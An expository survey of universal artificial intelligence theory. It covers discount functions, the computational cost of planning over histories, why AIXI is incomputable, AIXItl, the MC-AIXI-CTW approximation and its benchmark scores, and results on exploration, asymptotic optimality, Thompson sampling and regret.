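Kim and Lee's guarantee for AIQI has a similar limit. It extends to other consistent discount functions if their weights fall at least as fast as geometric ones, which keeps the effective horizon bounded, but age-based weights fall too slowly to meet this condition.

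### What remains a choice

These theorems can rule out a discount function as inconsistent, or show what an agent using it cannot learn. They don't determine how much a reward in cycle 1,000 should count compared with one in cycle 1.

Hutter favours weighting the reward in cycle k by 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number k. The effective horizon then grows faster than any computable function. A designer can still make the agent less patient by making later rewards smaller. But these weights also, oddly, favour cycles whose numbers are easy to describe, so a reward in cycle 2^20 counts for much more than one in a typical cycle nearby.

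According to Lattimore and Hutter, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed leaving rewards undiscounted and letting the environment limit their total. Whoever defines the rewards, rather than the agent's designer, then decides how far ahead the agent should look.

The choice of discount weights matters less for measuring performance over a very long life. Hutter proves that if the average reward and the discounted value both converge, they converge to the same limit for any non-increasing weights with a finite sum. This result applies to a given sequence of rewards, but agents with different weights will generally act differently and so produce different sequences.

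Hutter was unsure whether the horizon is a central problem for any planning agent or a minor detail as long as it is large and easy to describe. He conjectured that an unlimited horizon works for AIXI in environments where the consequences of actions don't extend too far into the future, but he had no proof.

It seems best to treat the discount function as part of the agent's goal, like the rewards, so that two agents with different discount functions can act differently without either making a mistake. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes the growing prize in cycle 3 and gets 0.75, while one with a lifetime of 110 cycles waits until the last cycle and gets 0.99.

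## What planning over histories costs to compute

Looking further ahead also takes more computation, because each extra cycle multiplies the number of possible futures. If an agent has 2 actions and can receive 2 percepts, one cycle can go four ways, so ten cycles have 4^10 possible futures, or about a million. An ordinary computer can work through that many quickly.

The recursion takes far less computation than listing every policy because it finds the best action after each history separately. A deterministic policy for ten cycles specifies an action for every sequence of percepts the agent might have received. With two possible percepts per cycle, there is one such sequence before the first cycle, two before the second, and 512 before the tenth, or 1,023 in all. With two possible actions after each sequence, there are 2^1023 policies, a number with 308 digits.

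This saving soon stops being enough. With 5 actions and 100 percepts, ten cycles have 500^10 possible futures, or about 10^27. A computer processing a billion per second would need 31 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) calls the computation required for the full tree "unacceptable for all but tiny values" of the horizon.

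### Why recurring states are cheaper

An MDP with 100 states and 5 actions has as many possible paths over ten cycles, but planning in it takes only about 500,000 operations. In each cycle, for each state and action, the computer sums the values of the 100 possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the number of operations per cycle as proportional to the number of states squared times the number of actions, which here is 50,000.

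The MDP takes less computation because its paths merge. Huge numbers of paths pass through state 37 with four cycles left, and the best the agent can do from there is the same for all of them, so the computer works out that value once and reuses it. When states are complete histories, two different paths never arrive at the same state, so the computer can't reuse any values. Looking 20 cycles ahead instead of ten doubles the work for the MDP to a million operations, but squares the number of futures in the tree, to about 10^54.

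Histories can sometimes be merged even under partial observability. After 20 reports in the Tiger problem, there are about a million possible sequences of "left" and "right", but they lead to just 21 belief states.

Merging histories into states helps only if there are few enough states. An environment described by 30 yes-or-no features can have about a billion states, and if the computation grows with the square of the number of states, planning takes on the order of 10^18 operations.

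### Planning in MDPs and POMDPs

Complexity theory describes how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with the length of its description. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) summarizes earlier results on planning when the agent knows the environment's rules. The table adds the horizon each result assumes.

| Environment | Horizon | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | Finite, at most polynomially long | P-complete |
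| MDP | Infinite, with discounting | P-complete |
| POMDP | Finite, at most polynomially long | PSPACE-complete |
| POMDP | Infinite | Undecidable |

P-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. For MDPs, the description lists every state. The limit on the horizon matters because a very large number can be short to write down. A horizon of 2^100 cycles takes 101 binary digits to write, but working backwards through it takes 2^100 rounds. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) notes that earlier work on finite horizons left the case of such long horizons open for ordinary MDPs.

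Determining whether any policy for a POMDP has an expected reward above a given threshold is PSPACE-complete. It takes only a polynomial amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time. Tree search, for example, saves memory by exploring one path at a time and discarding each branch after computing its value. Leike and Hutter add that the problem is equally hard when actions reveal information about the hidden state but never change it, so the difficulty can come entirely from deciding what to find out.

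With an infinite horizon, no program can answer such questions correctly for every POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) reports that this is true under several definitions of optimality. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* extends the result to policies that only approximately maximize discounted reward. This extension seems too strong, because with discounting, a program can ignore rewards beyond some finite horizon and stay within any fixed margin of error. It then has only a finite tree to search, so the approximate problem is solvable in principle.

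### The cost of the tree and the cost of the mixture

These results assume that the agent knows the environment's probabilities. AIXI gets them from the universal mixture, which has a cost of its own. Hutter calculates the combined cost for a restricted mixture that contains only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. Choosing one action with a lookahead of h cycles takes time of the order

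(number of actions × number of percepts)^h × 2^l × t

The first factor is the computation needed to search the tree, and 2^l × t is the computation needed to evaluate the mixture. They multiply because the agent must compute the mixture's probability for every path. With the small tree of a million futures and programs of up to 20 bits, choosing one action takes about a trillion program runs.

Planning over histories requires computing both a search tree and a mixture over environments, and reducing the computation for one doesn't change the computation for the other. An agent that already knows its environment needs to compute only the tree. An agent that predicts a sequence one bit at a time spends almost all its computation on the mixture, because its tree is one cycle deep.

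Hutter illustrates this with chess. The restricted agent is at least as good as any player that searches the whole game tree by brute force, and takes 2^l times as long. He writes that the agent would be useless in practice even if the factor 2^l didn't matter, because a brute-force player given a reasonable amount of time plays very poor chess.

### AIXI is not computable, even in the limit

AIXI's mixture has no limits on program length or running time, so no computer can calculate it exactly. A program that has produced nothing for a billion steps might still produce the next percept, and no general method can determine whether it will. Genewein and colleagues call this incomputability the "big crux" of the theory.

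Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that AIXI is not computable. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. An environment could then run the same program and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows it, and 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviates. AIXI would never deviate, so it would always receive 0, and its expected value for continuing would fall toward 0. But the environment has a fixed positive weight in the mixture and has predicted every percept correctly, so the expected value of deviating is at least that weight. Eventually this exceeds the expected value of continuing, so AIXI must deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

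A weaker standard is computability in the limit. A program meets it if it keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when that has happened. For example, one can find out in the limit whether a given program ever stops by running it, answering "no" while it runs, and switching to "yes" if it stops. The answer changes at most once and ends up correct, but a "no" might still change later. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should meet at least this standard, since otherwise no ordinary computer can approximate it.

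Hutter wrote in 2007 that some algorithm produces a series of actions that converges to AIXI's action, though extremely slowly. Veness and colleagues likewise call AIXI "only asymptotically computable". Leike and Hutter correct this description, finding two obstacles to computing AIXI this way.

Ties are one obstacle. Suppose two actions have exactly the same value, and a program's estimates of them converge but keep alternating in which is higher. The program's choice of action then keeps switching. The agent would lose nothing by picking either action, but the program can't establish that they are tied.

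The remedy is to accept an action whose value is within a margin ε of the best. A program can then keep its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by a fixed amount, say 0.01. Once the estimates have nearly converged, the program stops switching.

The other obstacle arises with an infinite horizon, where Hutter's original definition of value counts rewards only in histories that go on forever. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action brings a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another brings a tiny reward and the environment continues with no further rewards. Under the original definition, the agent chooses the tiny reward. It also has to determine which histories never end, which is harder than determining whether a program stops.

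Leike and Hutter instead use a recursive definition of value, which counts every reward the agent receives before the environment ends. If rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only add to the total, so a program can approach the value from below. Under this definition, infinite-horizon AIXI with a margin ε is computable in the limit, and the margin can shrink to zero over time at any computable rate.

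Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is not computable in the limit applies only to the infinite-horizon agent with the original definition of value, and only for particular choices of the programming language that determines program lengths. They also prove that an exact AIXI with a fixed lifetime is not computable, but their bounds leave open whether it is computable in the limit.

If the agent knows its environment, and the environment is computable and never ends, then a nearly optimal policy is computable with any computable discounting. The tree may be far too large to search in practice, but it is finite. AIXI is incomputable because of its mixture over environments.

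Computability in the limit isn't enough for a working agent. The agent has to act after a finite amount of computation, and nobody can tell how good its choice is at that point.

### AIXItl

Hutter's bounded version, AIXItl, is computable. It considers every program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per cycle, rather than searching a tree of futures. In each cycle, it follows the program whose choice is best justified.

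Each program must output an action and an estimate of the future reward it can get. Hutter admits only programs with a mathematical proof that they never overestimate this reward. Without this requirement, the agent couldn't rely on the highest estimate, because a program could output any number. The agent also can't check the estimates directly, because the true expected reward under the universal mixture is not computable.

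Before its first cycle, AIXItl generates all strings up to a chosen proof length and keeps those that are valid proofs of this kind. It then discards any program from these proofs that is longer than l bits. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program on the complete history, sets the value estimate to zero for any program that exceeds t steps, and takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

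Suppose program A has an estimated value of 0.9 but a true value of 0.2, and program B has an estimated value of 0.6 and a true value of 0.7. Program C has a true value of 0.95, but only 0.1 can be proved. AIXItl discards A because no proof exists for its estimate. It then follows B, although C is better.

Hutter proved that AIXItl's claims are at least as high as those of any program within the limits on length, time and proof. A high claim guarantees a high expected reward because it comes with a proof, but the theorem gives no guarantee about programs like C, which act well for reasons they can't prove. Hutter doubts that a program can choose actions very well without some way of justifying them, but he admits that the justification might not yield a useful bound on reward.

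He also points out that a program may have to continue a strategy that another program started. In chess, for example, it is hard to take over a game from a player with a different plan, but easier to switch players between games.

AIXItl takes time of the order 2^l × t per cycle. If l is 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, and each program runs for a millionth of a second, one action takes 4 × 10^16 years. Searching for proofs before the first cycle takes even longer, because the time grows exponentially with the length of the proofs, which are typically much longer than the programs they are about. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) describes AIXItl as running in time of order t, which leaves out the factor of 2^l that makes it impractical.

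### How MC-AIXI-CTW predicts

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, the first approximation of AIXI that could run on an ordinary computer. It replaces both computation-heavy parts of AIXI, using context-tree weighting for the mixture and sampling for the search.

The agent writes its history as a string of bits and predicts the next percept one bit at a time. Its context trees look back over recent bits instead of whole observations. For each context, the agent counts how often the next bit was 0 and how often it was 1. After a zeros and b ones, the predicted probability of another 1 is

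(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

With three ones and one zero, that is 3.5/5 = 0.7. The agent adds its own actions to the string as context but does not predict them.

The right context tree isn't known in advance, so context tree weighting averages over all trees up to a maximum depth. It gives smaller trees more weight, much as the universal mixture favours short programs. With a maximum depth of one, there are only two trees, one that uses no context and one that uses the previous bit. Each starts with a weight of ½.

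Suppose the string is 0 1 0 1 0, and the agent uses the first bit only as context. The tree that uses no context gives the other four bits a probability of about 0.023. The tree that uses the previous bit as context gives them about 0.141, which is six times as much, so its weight rises from 1/2 to 6/7. This tree gives a probability of 0.83 that the next bit is 1, and the other tree gives 0.5. The weighted average is 0.79.

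With greater depth, the number of trees explodes. Averaging over them one by one would take time of the order 2^(2^D) for a maximum depth of D bits. Context-tree weighting gets exactly the same average from a recursion:

P(node) = ½ × P(counts at this node) + ½ × P(left child) × P(right child)

Here P(counts at this node) is the probability of the data if the tree stops at this node, and the other term covers all the ways of splitting the node further. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path through the tree, so an update takes about D steps. D was 96 in most of the experiments.

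The agent has a separate context tree for each bit of the percept, since the third bit of a reward may depend on different things from the first bit of an observation. The amount of computation an update takes doesn't depend on how long the agent has been running, so the agent can run for millions of cycles without slowing down.

### How it plans

To choose an action, the agent simulates possible futures that start from its actual history. It begins with an empty search tree and repeats the following steps:

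1. At each history already in the search tree, it picks the action with the highest score. The score is the action's average simulated return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, plus a bonus that is larger for actions it has tried less often.
2. It draws a percept at random from its model, adds it to the simulated history and updates the model as if the percept were real.
3. When it reaches a history that is new to the search tree, it adds that history and picks its remaining actions at random up to the horizon.
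4. It adds up the rewards and updates the averages along the path. Then it restores the model to its original condition.

The bonus for an action is C × √(ln N / n), where N is the number of simulations that have passed through this history, n is the number that then took this action, and C is a constant. Suppose action A has averaged 0.6 in 90 simulations and action B has averaged 0.5 in 10. With C = 0.5, adding the bonus to each average gives A a score of 0.71 and B a score of 0.84, so the next simulation tries B. Bad actions get fewer and fewer simulations, and most simulations go to the promising parts of the tree.

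Because the agent updates its model inside each simulation, it can in principle account for the value of information, as a full tree search does. As the number of simulations grows, the value estimates converge to those a full search would give for the same model. The proof treats histories as Markov states and applies an existing theorem about MDPs.

On the 4 × 4 grid, the agent has four actions, two possible percepts and a horizon of 12 cycles, so there are 8^12, or about 69 billion, possible futures. The agent performed well with 500 simulations per action.

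### Test problems and scores

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and a version of Pac-Man. In Extended Tiger, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and must stand up before opening a door. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent moves at random. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock whenever it has just won with rock and otherwise plays at random.

The agent first learned a model while often acting at random. It then played 5,000 cycles without deliberate exploration. The table shows what it needed to get close to the best possible score on each small problem, along with its average reward per cycle. The last column gives the reward with a simpler search that tries each possible next action, picks all later actions at random and builds no tree.

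| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Reward | Reward with simpler search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese Maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
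| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The agent matched or beat both competitors, Active-LZ and U-Tree, on every problem they could run. U-Tree splits histories into states whenever the split helps predict reward.

The Tiger score is slightly above the 1.08 or so that an agent earns by waiting until one side leads by two reports. The difference is probably luck, since opening one more or one fewer wrong door changes the average by 0.022. The same kind of agent scored far lower on Tiger in the comparison with Self-AIXI, where it had a fiftieth of the simulations per action and less than half the experience. Its performance clearly depends on how much computation it gets. At 10.6 seconds per action, the 5,000 test cycles in Tiger take about 15 hours.

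These problems provide little evidence about the value of deep planning, because the simpler search did about as well in six of the eight. Extended Tiger is the clear exception. The agent has to listen, stand up and open the right door in that order, and choosing later actions at random rarely produces that sequence. Veness and colleagues suggest that in most of their tests, an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead.

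Pac-Man was a harder test. The maze has 17 × 17 cells, and the game has about 10^60 possible states. The agent saw 16 bits at a time and looked only four cycles ahead. Its play improved with more experience and with more simulations. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to hunt ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

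### What the approximation gives up

MC-AIXI-CTW can predict well only if a limited number of recent bits is enough to predict what comes next. Veness and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. The best tree might be so large that the agent would need an impractical amount of experience to fill in the tree's counts.

The agent built by Veness and colleagues also needs a separate exploration rule. Planning over the whole tree would make this rule unnecessary, but with a horizon of only five cycles, as in the Tiger problem, almost all the later benefit of what the agent learns falls outside its plans. They therefore made it act at random with a probability that started at 0.99 and was still about 0.08 after 25,000 cycles. They say that the full Bayesian solution is intractable unless the horizon is unrealistically small.

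The theoretical guarantees are also narrower. The argument that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible covers environments that are stationary and ergodic and whose probabilities depend on a fixed number of recent cycles. AIXI uses complete histories to avoid such assumptions, but its first practical approximation reintroduces them. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is not completely rigorous even under these assumptions.

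### Later approximations

Veness and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for search by having simulations choose later actions using a learned prediction of what the agent would do, instead of at random. This improved performance in Cheese Maze and other problems. Self-AIXI extends this idea, and *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) presents it as a way to approximate AIXI "without exhaustive search". AIQI's computable version does not simulate futures at all.

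Other work changes the model. AIXI-MDP, which Catt describes, considers only Markov environments. It is computable and can do well in those environments, but in others it can at best learn the closest Markov approximation. The logical state abstractions of Yang-Zhao and colleagues let the agent use chosen features of its history instead of the last few bits. Catt also reports that feature reinforcement learning with context trees needed much less time than MC-AIXI-CTW. Compress and control uses data compression techniques to learn the expected total reward directly, without a model of the environment.

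Catt argues that if researchers keep improving approximations of AIXI, they will eventually reach practical general intelligence. The progress so far is weak evidence for this. The large reductions in computation have come from considering fewer environments, merging histories into states or searching less, so the approximations that need less computation look more and more like the alternatives to AIXI.

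## Whether an agent can learn when no state recurs

A learner in an MDP can estimate probabilities by counting. If it has taken an action 40 times in the same state and reached the next room 30 times, it estimates the probability at 0.75, and more visits make the estimate more accurate. An agent whose states are complete histories visits each state at most once, so it has no repeated visits to count. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such an agent can't reject false models in the usual way, by comparing their transition probabilities with observed frequencies.

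Merging histories makes states recur, but the agent first has to find a good way to merge them. AIXI instead assumes that a single rule governs its environment for its whole life. Every percept is evidence about every rule in the universal mixture, so the agent can learn which rule is true without ever returning to a state.

### What the mixture learns

Suppose a program of K bits generates a sequence of zeros and ones. The mixture gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K), because this program alone contributes that much. This probability is the product of the probabilities the mixture gave to each bit in turn. Each time the mixture favours the wrong bit, it gives the actual bit a probability below one half, which cuts the product by more than half. The mixture therefore favours the wrong bit fewer than K times, however long the sequence is.

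Solomonoff proved a similar bound for random sequences. Hutter states it for the probability that the next bit is 0. If K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the true probabilities μ, then, up to a constant,

expected sum over all cycles of (mixture's probability − true probability)² ≤ ½ ln 2 × K(μ)

When the mixture's probabilities add up to 1, its error for the probability of a 1 is as large as its error for the probability of a 0. Including both errors doubles the bound to ln 2 × K(μ). With K(μ) = 20, the bound for either error alone is about 7, so the mixture can be wrong by 0.1 or more in at most about 700 cycles on average.

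For a sequence without randomness, the bound follows from the product of the probabilities given to the actual bits. If a is one of these probabilities, (1 − a)² is at most −½ ln a. The sum of (1 − a)² over all cycles is therefore at most −½ times the natural logarithm of the product, and this is at most ½ ln 2 × K.

Hutter extends the result to agents by conditioning on their actions. The mixture's predictions then converge to the true probabilities in any computable environment, but only along the history that the agent's actions produce.

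Suppose an agent never opens a certain door. The hypotheses "the door hides nothing" and "the door hides a large reward" predict the same percepts as long as it stays shut, so the evidence never changes their relative weights. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) note that AIXI learns the value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it doesn't take.

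Hutter calls an environment uniform if accurate predictions for the chosen action guarantee similarly accurate predictions for the other actions. Guessing the next bit of a sequence is a uniform task, because the agent sees the bit whether or not it guessed correctly. Hutter acknowledges that some relevant environments are not uniform.

### Heaven and Hell

Two examples from Hutter show why good predictions don't guarantee good rewards. In Heaven and Hell, the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and there are two possible worlds. In one, starting with 0 leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 in every cycle, and starting with 1 leads to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. In the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. In both worlds, actions after the first cycle don't affect the reward.

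An agent that knows which world it is in earns a total reward of m over m cycles. An agent that doesn't know has to guess, and whichever action it picks first, it earns nothing in one of the two worlds. If it picks by tossing a coin, it earns only m/2 on average in each. It learns which world it is in from its first percept, but by then it can no longer increase its reward.

Hutter suggests a more lenient standard, which compares each decision with the best one available after the same history. The wrong first action then counts as one mistake instead of m lost rewards. This seems fair because the agent had no information when it chose, but it also means that an agent in hell counts as acting perfectly from the second cycle on.

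### OnlyOne

In OnlyOne, a single action gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. The agent can recover from any mistake by trying another action in the next cycle. If it takes 20 bits to specify the correct action, there are 2^20 candidates, or about a million. Whatever order the agent tries them in, the correct one may come last, after 1,048,575 failures. If each candidate is equally likely to be correct, the agent fails about half a million times on average.

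Each serious mistake by a predictor eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, but a failed action in OnlyOne eliminates only one of a million candidates. Hutter concludes that no useful bound on an agent's mistakes can depend on the environment's complexity K alone. He considers agents with far more possible actions than cycles in their lifetimes, so a bound of 2^K is useless.

It can become useful if the agent receives information about the task. If early percepts reveal 17 of the 20 bits, only eight possible actions remain. Hutter applies the same idea to learning from a teacher.

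### Optimality that every policy has

No agent can do well in every world, so researchers need another standard for a good learner. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes the main difficulty as finding a notion of optimality that is strong enough but achievable.

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that always takes the same action.

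To see why, suppose a rival does better than some policy in one environment. The two policies must act differently after some history. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the original policy's next action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The original policy does better there, so the rival does not beat it everywhere. This environment is computable even if the policy isn't, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action.

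A stronger standard averages a policy's value over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this average as a measure of intelligence. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if the measure and the agent use the same programming language to determine which environments are simple. Leike and Hutter prove that if the agent uses a different language, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. With some choices of language for the measure, a policy of doing nothing gets almost the highest score.

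### Priors that lock AIXI into bad behaviour

They obtain these results with what they call a dogmatic prior, which can be built around any computable policy, however foolish. The prior adds to the ordinary mixture a world that behaves exactly as that mixture predicts while the agent follows the policy, but sends the agent to hell after its first deviation. For example, this world could have 91 per cent of the weight and the ordinary mixture 9 per cent.

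Deviating is then worth at most 0.09, because the agent assigns probability 0.91 to getting a reward of 0 forever afterwards. It will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects a value above 0.1 from it. The agent never sees evidence against this belief, because the punishing world and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions until it deviates. If the policy guesses only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do worse than random guessing.

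The language behind this prior can be close to an ordinary one. In the example, it makes other programs only about four bits longer. For a pure predictor, the extra length adds at most four to the bound on serious mistakes, but for an agent the prior can prevent all exploration. An agent with a horizon of one avoids this problem in sequence prediction, because future punishment doesn't affect its choices.

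If AIXI has a fixed lifetime, a language can also make it indifferent between all actions. Each program in this language starts with a random string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. When AIXI averages over all such strings, its actions have no effect on the percepts it predicts.

Leike and Hutter regard both languages as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural language. Requiring a short translation into some standard language leaves open how to choose the standard. The theorem implies that AIXI's definition alone can't guarantee good behaviour, though not that a dogmatic AIXI is likely.

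### Agents that stop exploring

Asymptotic optimality is a more demanding standard. The strong version requires the gap between the agent's value and the best possible value to shrink to zero in every environment of the class. The weak version requires only the average gap over time to shrink to zero, so the agent can keep making serious mistakes forever as long as the fraction of time they take up shrinks to zero. Both versions compare the agent with the best policy from the history it has reached.

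Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They add that his proof covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior in this class. Meulemans and colleagues more cautiously say that a bad choice of prior can prevent AIXI from converging to optimal behaviour.

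*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with a much smaller class of worlds. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 forever, with probability 1/2, or gives 0 until some unknown cycle i and 1 from then on. Each i has probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)), counting cycles from 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

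In cycle 0, the probability that action 1 already gives a reward is 1/4. Trying it once is worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from always taking action 0. Suppose instead that the agent tries action 1 in cycle 100 and gets no reward. The probability that action 1 never gives a reward is then 102/103. Another attempt is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.46, which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If action 1 starts giving a reward in cycle 150, the agent will get half the reward it could from then on.

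Adding exploration to a deterministic policy is not enough for strong optimality. Lattimore and Hutter consider a world where "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a strongly optimal policy must, after some point, never press "down" three times in a row, because doing so loses too much reward. But in another computable world, the third consecutive "down" after that point gives a reward of 1, as does each consecutive "down" that follows. Pressing only "down" would be worth 0.81 there, but the agent never discovers this and gets at most 0.5.

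This argument does not apply to a randomized policy, because it can always keep a small chance of running a long test while its expected loss shrinks to zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, built such an agent, called Inq. The more Inq expects to learn about its environment from exploring, the more likely it is to explore. If its horizon is bounded, its value approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment.

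Simpler exploration rules don't achieve this. Suppose an agent explores in cycle t with probability 1/t, but an action reveals something only in cycles 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. After cycle 1,024, the agent has less than a one in a thousand chance of ever exploring in one of these cycles again.

### The self-optimizing theorem

The agent's prospects of learning improve if it can rule out some environments in advance. Hutter calls a policy self-optimizing for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment in the class. He proved that if a class has such a policy, the Bayesian agent that uses a mixture over the class is self-optimizing too.

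The Bayesian agent maximizes the weighted average of rewards over the class, so its weighted average loss is no larger than that of the self-optimizing policy, which shrinks to zero. The loss in each environment is never negative, so it must shrink to zero as well. For example, if an environment has a weight of 2^(−20) and the average loss is a billionth, the loss in that environment is at most about 0.001.

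The theorem covers bandits, repeated games, prediction problems, ergodic MDPs and some POMDPs. It doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, because the Heaven and Hell example shows that no policy is self-optimizing there. The guarantee also holds only for an agent whose mixture is limited to the chosen class. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can get stuck on a bad arm in a bandit problem, because its mixture includes environments that penalize trying another arm.

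Agents can also learn in some classes of environments larger than MDPs and POMDPs. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, give sufficient conditions for an agent to reach the best long-run reward even if percepts depend on the past in arbitrary ways. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) describes an agent that assumes its environment is one of the more rewarding candidates until the evidence contradicts this. For finite classes, this agent eventually acts optimally in every cycle. In Heaven and Hell, it would still have to guess which action leads to heaven, and it would count as asymptotically optimal even if it guessed wrong.

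### Thompson sampling

Another remedy keeps a broad mixture but changes how the agent uses it to choose actions. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study such an agent in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then draws again. William Thompson proposed this kind of sampling for bandits in 1933.

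In the example where AIXI's simplified version gives up after cycle 100, this agent still has a nearly 1 per cent chance of drawing a world in which action 1 has started to yield reward. If it draws one, it tries the action and learns whether it yields reward. If the action never does, each failure lowers the probability of such worlds, so the tests become rarer.

Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value shrinks to zero in every environment in the countable class covered by its mixture. The true environment keeps a positive weight, and the agent keeps testing policies that are optimal in the remaining candidate environments. Candidates whose predictions about these policies are wrong lose their weight.

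Suppose the value of each such policy in every remaining candidate environment is within 0.01 of its value in the true environment. The policy that is best in the true environment is then worth at most 0.01 less in the drawn environment, and the policy the agent follows is worth at least as much there. The agent's policy may be worth up to 0.01 less in the true environment than in the drawn one, so it is within 0.02 of the optimum.

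The agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues describe a case in which testing a possible reward takes two steps. After the first step, turning back would be better, but the agent always continues the test. The tests become rarer but never stop, and with γ = 0.9, the agent loses at least 0.045 in value each time it continues one.

Thompson sampling can also do much worse than a Bayesian agent on average. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.99, one of 100 other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. Over 100 cycles, the Bayesian agent stays with the safe arm and loses a total of 1 relative to always choosing the best arm. The Thompson agent tries about 50 arms before finding the best one and loses about 50. This problem is a small version of OnlyOne with a good safe option, which makes it sensible to give up on exploring.

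### When mistakes can be repaired

Regret is how much less total reward an agent gets than if it had followed the best policy from the start, so it counts the reward lost by falling into hell, which asymptotic optimality ignores. Regret is sublinear if the average loss per cycle shrinks to zero, which no agent can achieve in Heaven and Hell.

Leike and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is recoverable. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy up to cycle t and the optimal policy afterwards. In a recoverable environment, the difference between its future value and that of an agent that acted optimally all along shrinks to zero as t grows. Under this assumption, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret, and so does any other agent whose expected gap shrinks to zero.

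The result also requires discount weights that stay positive and always decrease, with an effective horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. A fixed horizon meets this requirement but makes recoverability hard to achieve. If recovering from a mistake takes ten cycles, those cycles carry 65 per cent of the weight when γ is 0.9, however old the agent is.

Leike and colleagues suggest weighting cycle t by e^(−√t)/√t, which makes the horizon grow roughly as the square root of the agent's age. The next ten cycles then carry about 39 per cent of the remaining weight at cycle 100, 5 per cent at cycle 10,000 and 0.5 per cent at cycle 1,000,000. With such a growing horizon, every finite POMDP is recoverable if some policy leads from any state to any other.

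An agent can have low regret without the gap disappearing. For example, an agent that pulls the worse of two arms in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does so only 20 times in the first million cycles. Its regret is small, though each mistake is as bad as the first.

### How long learning takes

These theorems don't give a learning time. Lattimore and colleagues do, for an agent that knows its environment is one of N candidates. The candidates can depend on the complete history in any way and need not be ergodic. Their algorithm, MERL, works as follows:

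1. It looks for the two remaining candidates and the policy for which the predicted returns differ most.
2. If they differ by more than a set amount, it follows that policy for about one effective horizon and compares the actual return with both predictions.
3. It eliminates a candidate once its prediction errors over many such tests are too large to be chance.
4. If all remaining candidates nearly agree, it follows the best policy for one of them.

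MERL therefore gathers statistics about candidates instead of states. With high probability, the number of cycles in which its value is more than ε below the optimum is at most of the order

N / (ε²(1 − γ)³)

times a squared logarithm. Values here are discounted sums, so they can be as high as 1/(1 − γ). For ten candidates, γ = 0.9, a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible 10 and 95 per cent confidence, the full formula gives about 10^13 cycles. At one cycle per second, that is about 400,000 years, so the exact bound has no practical use.

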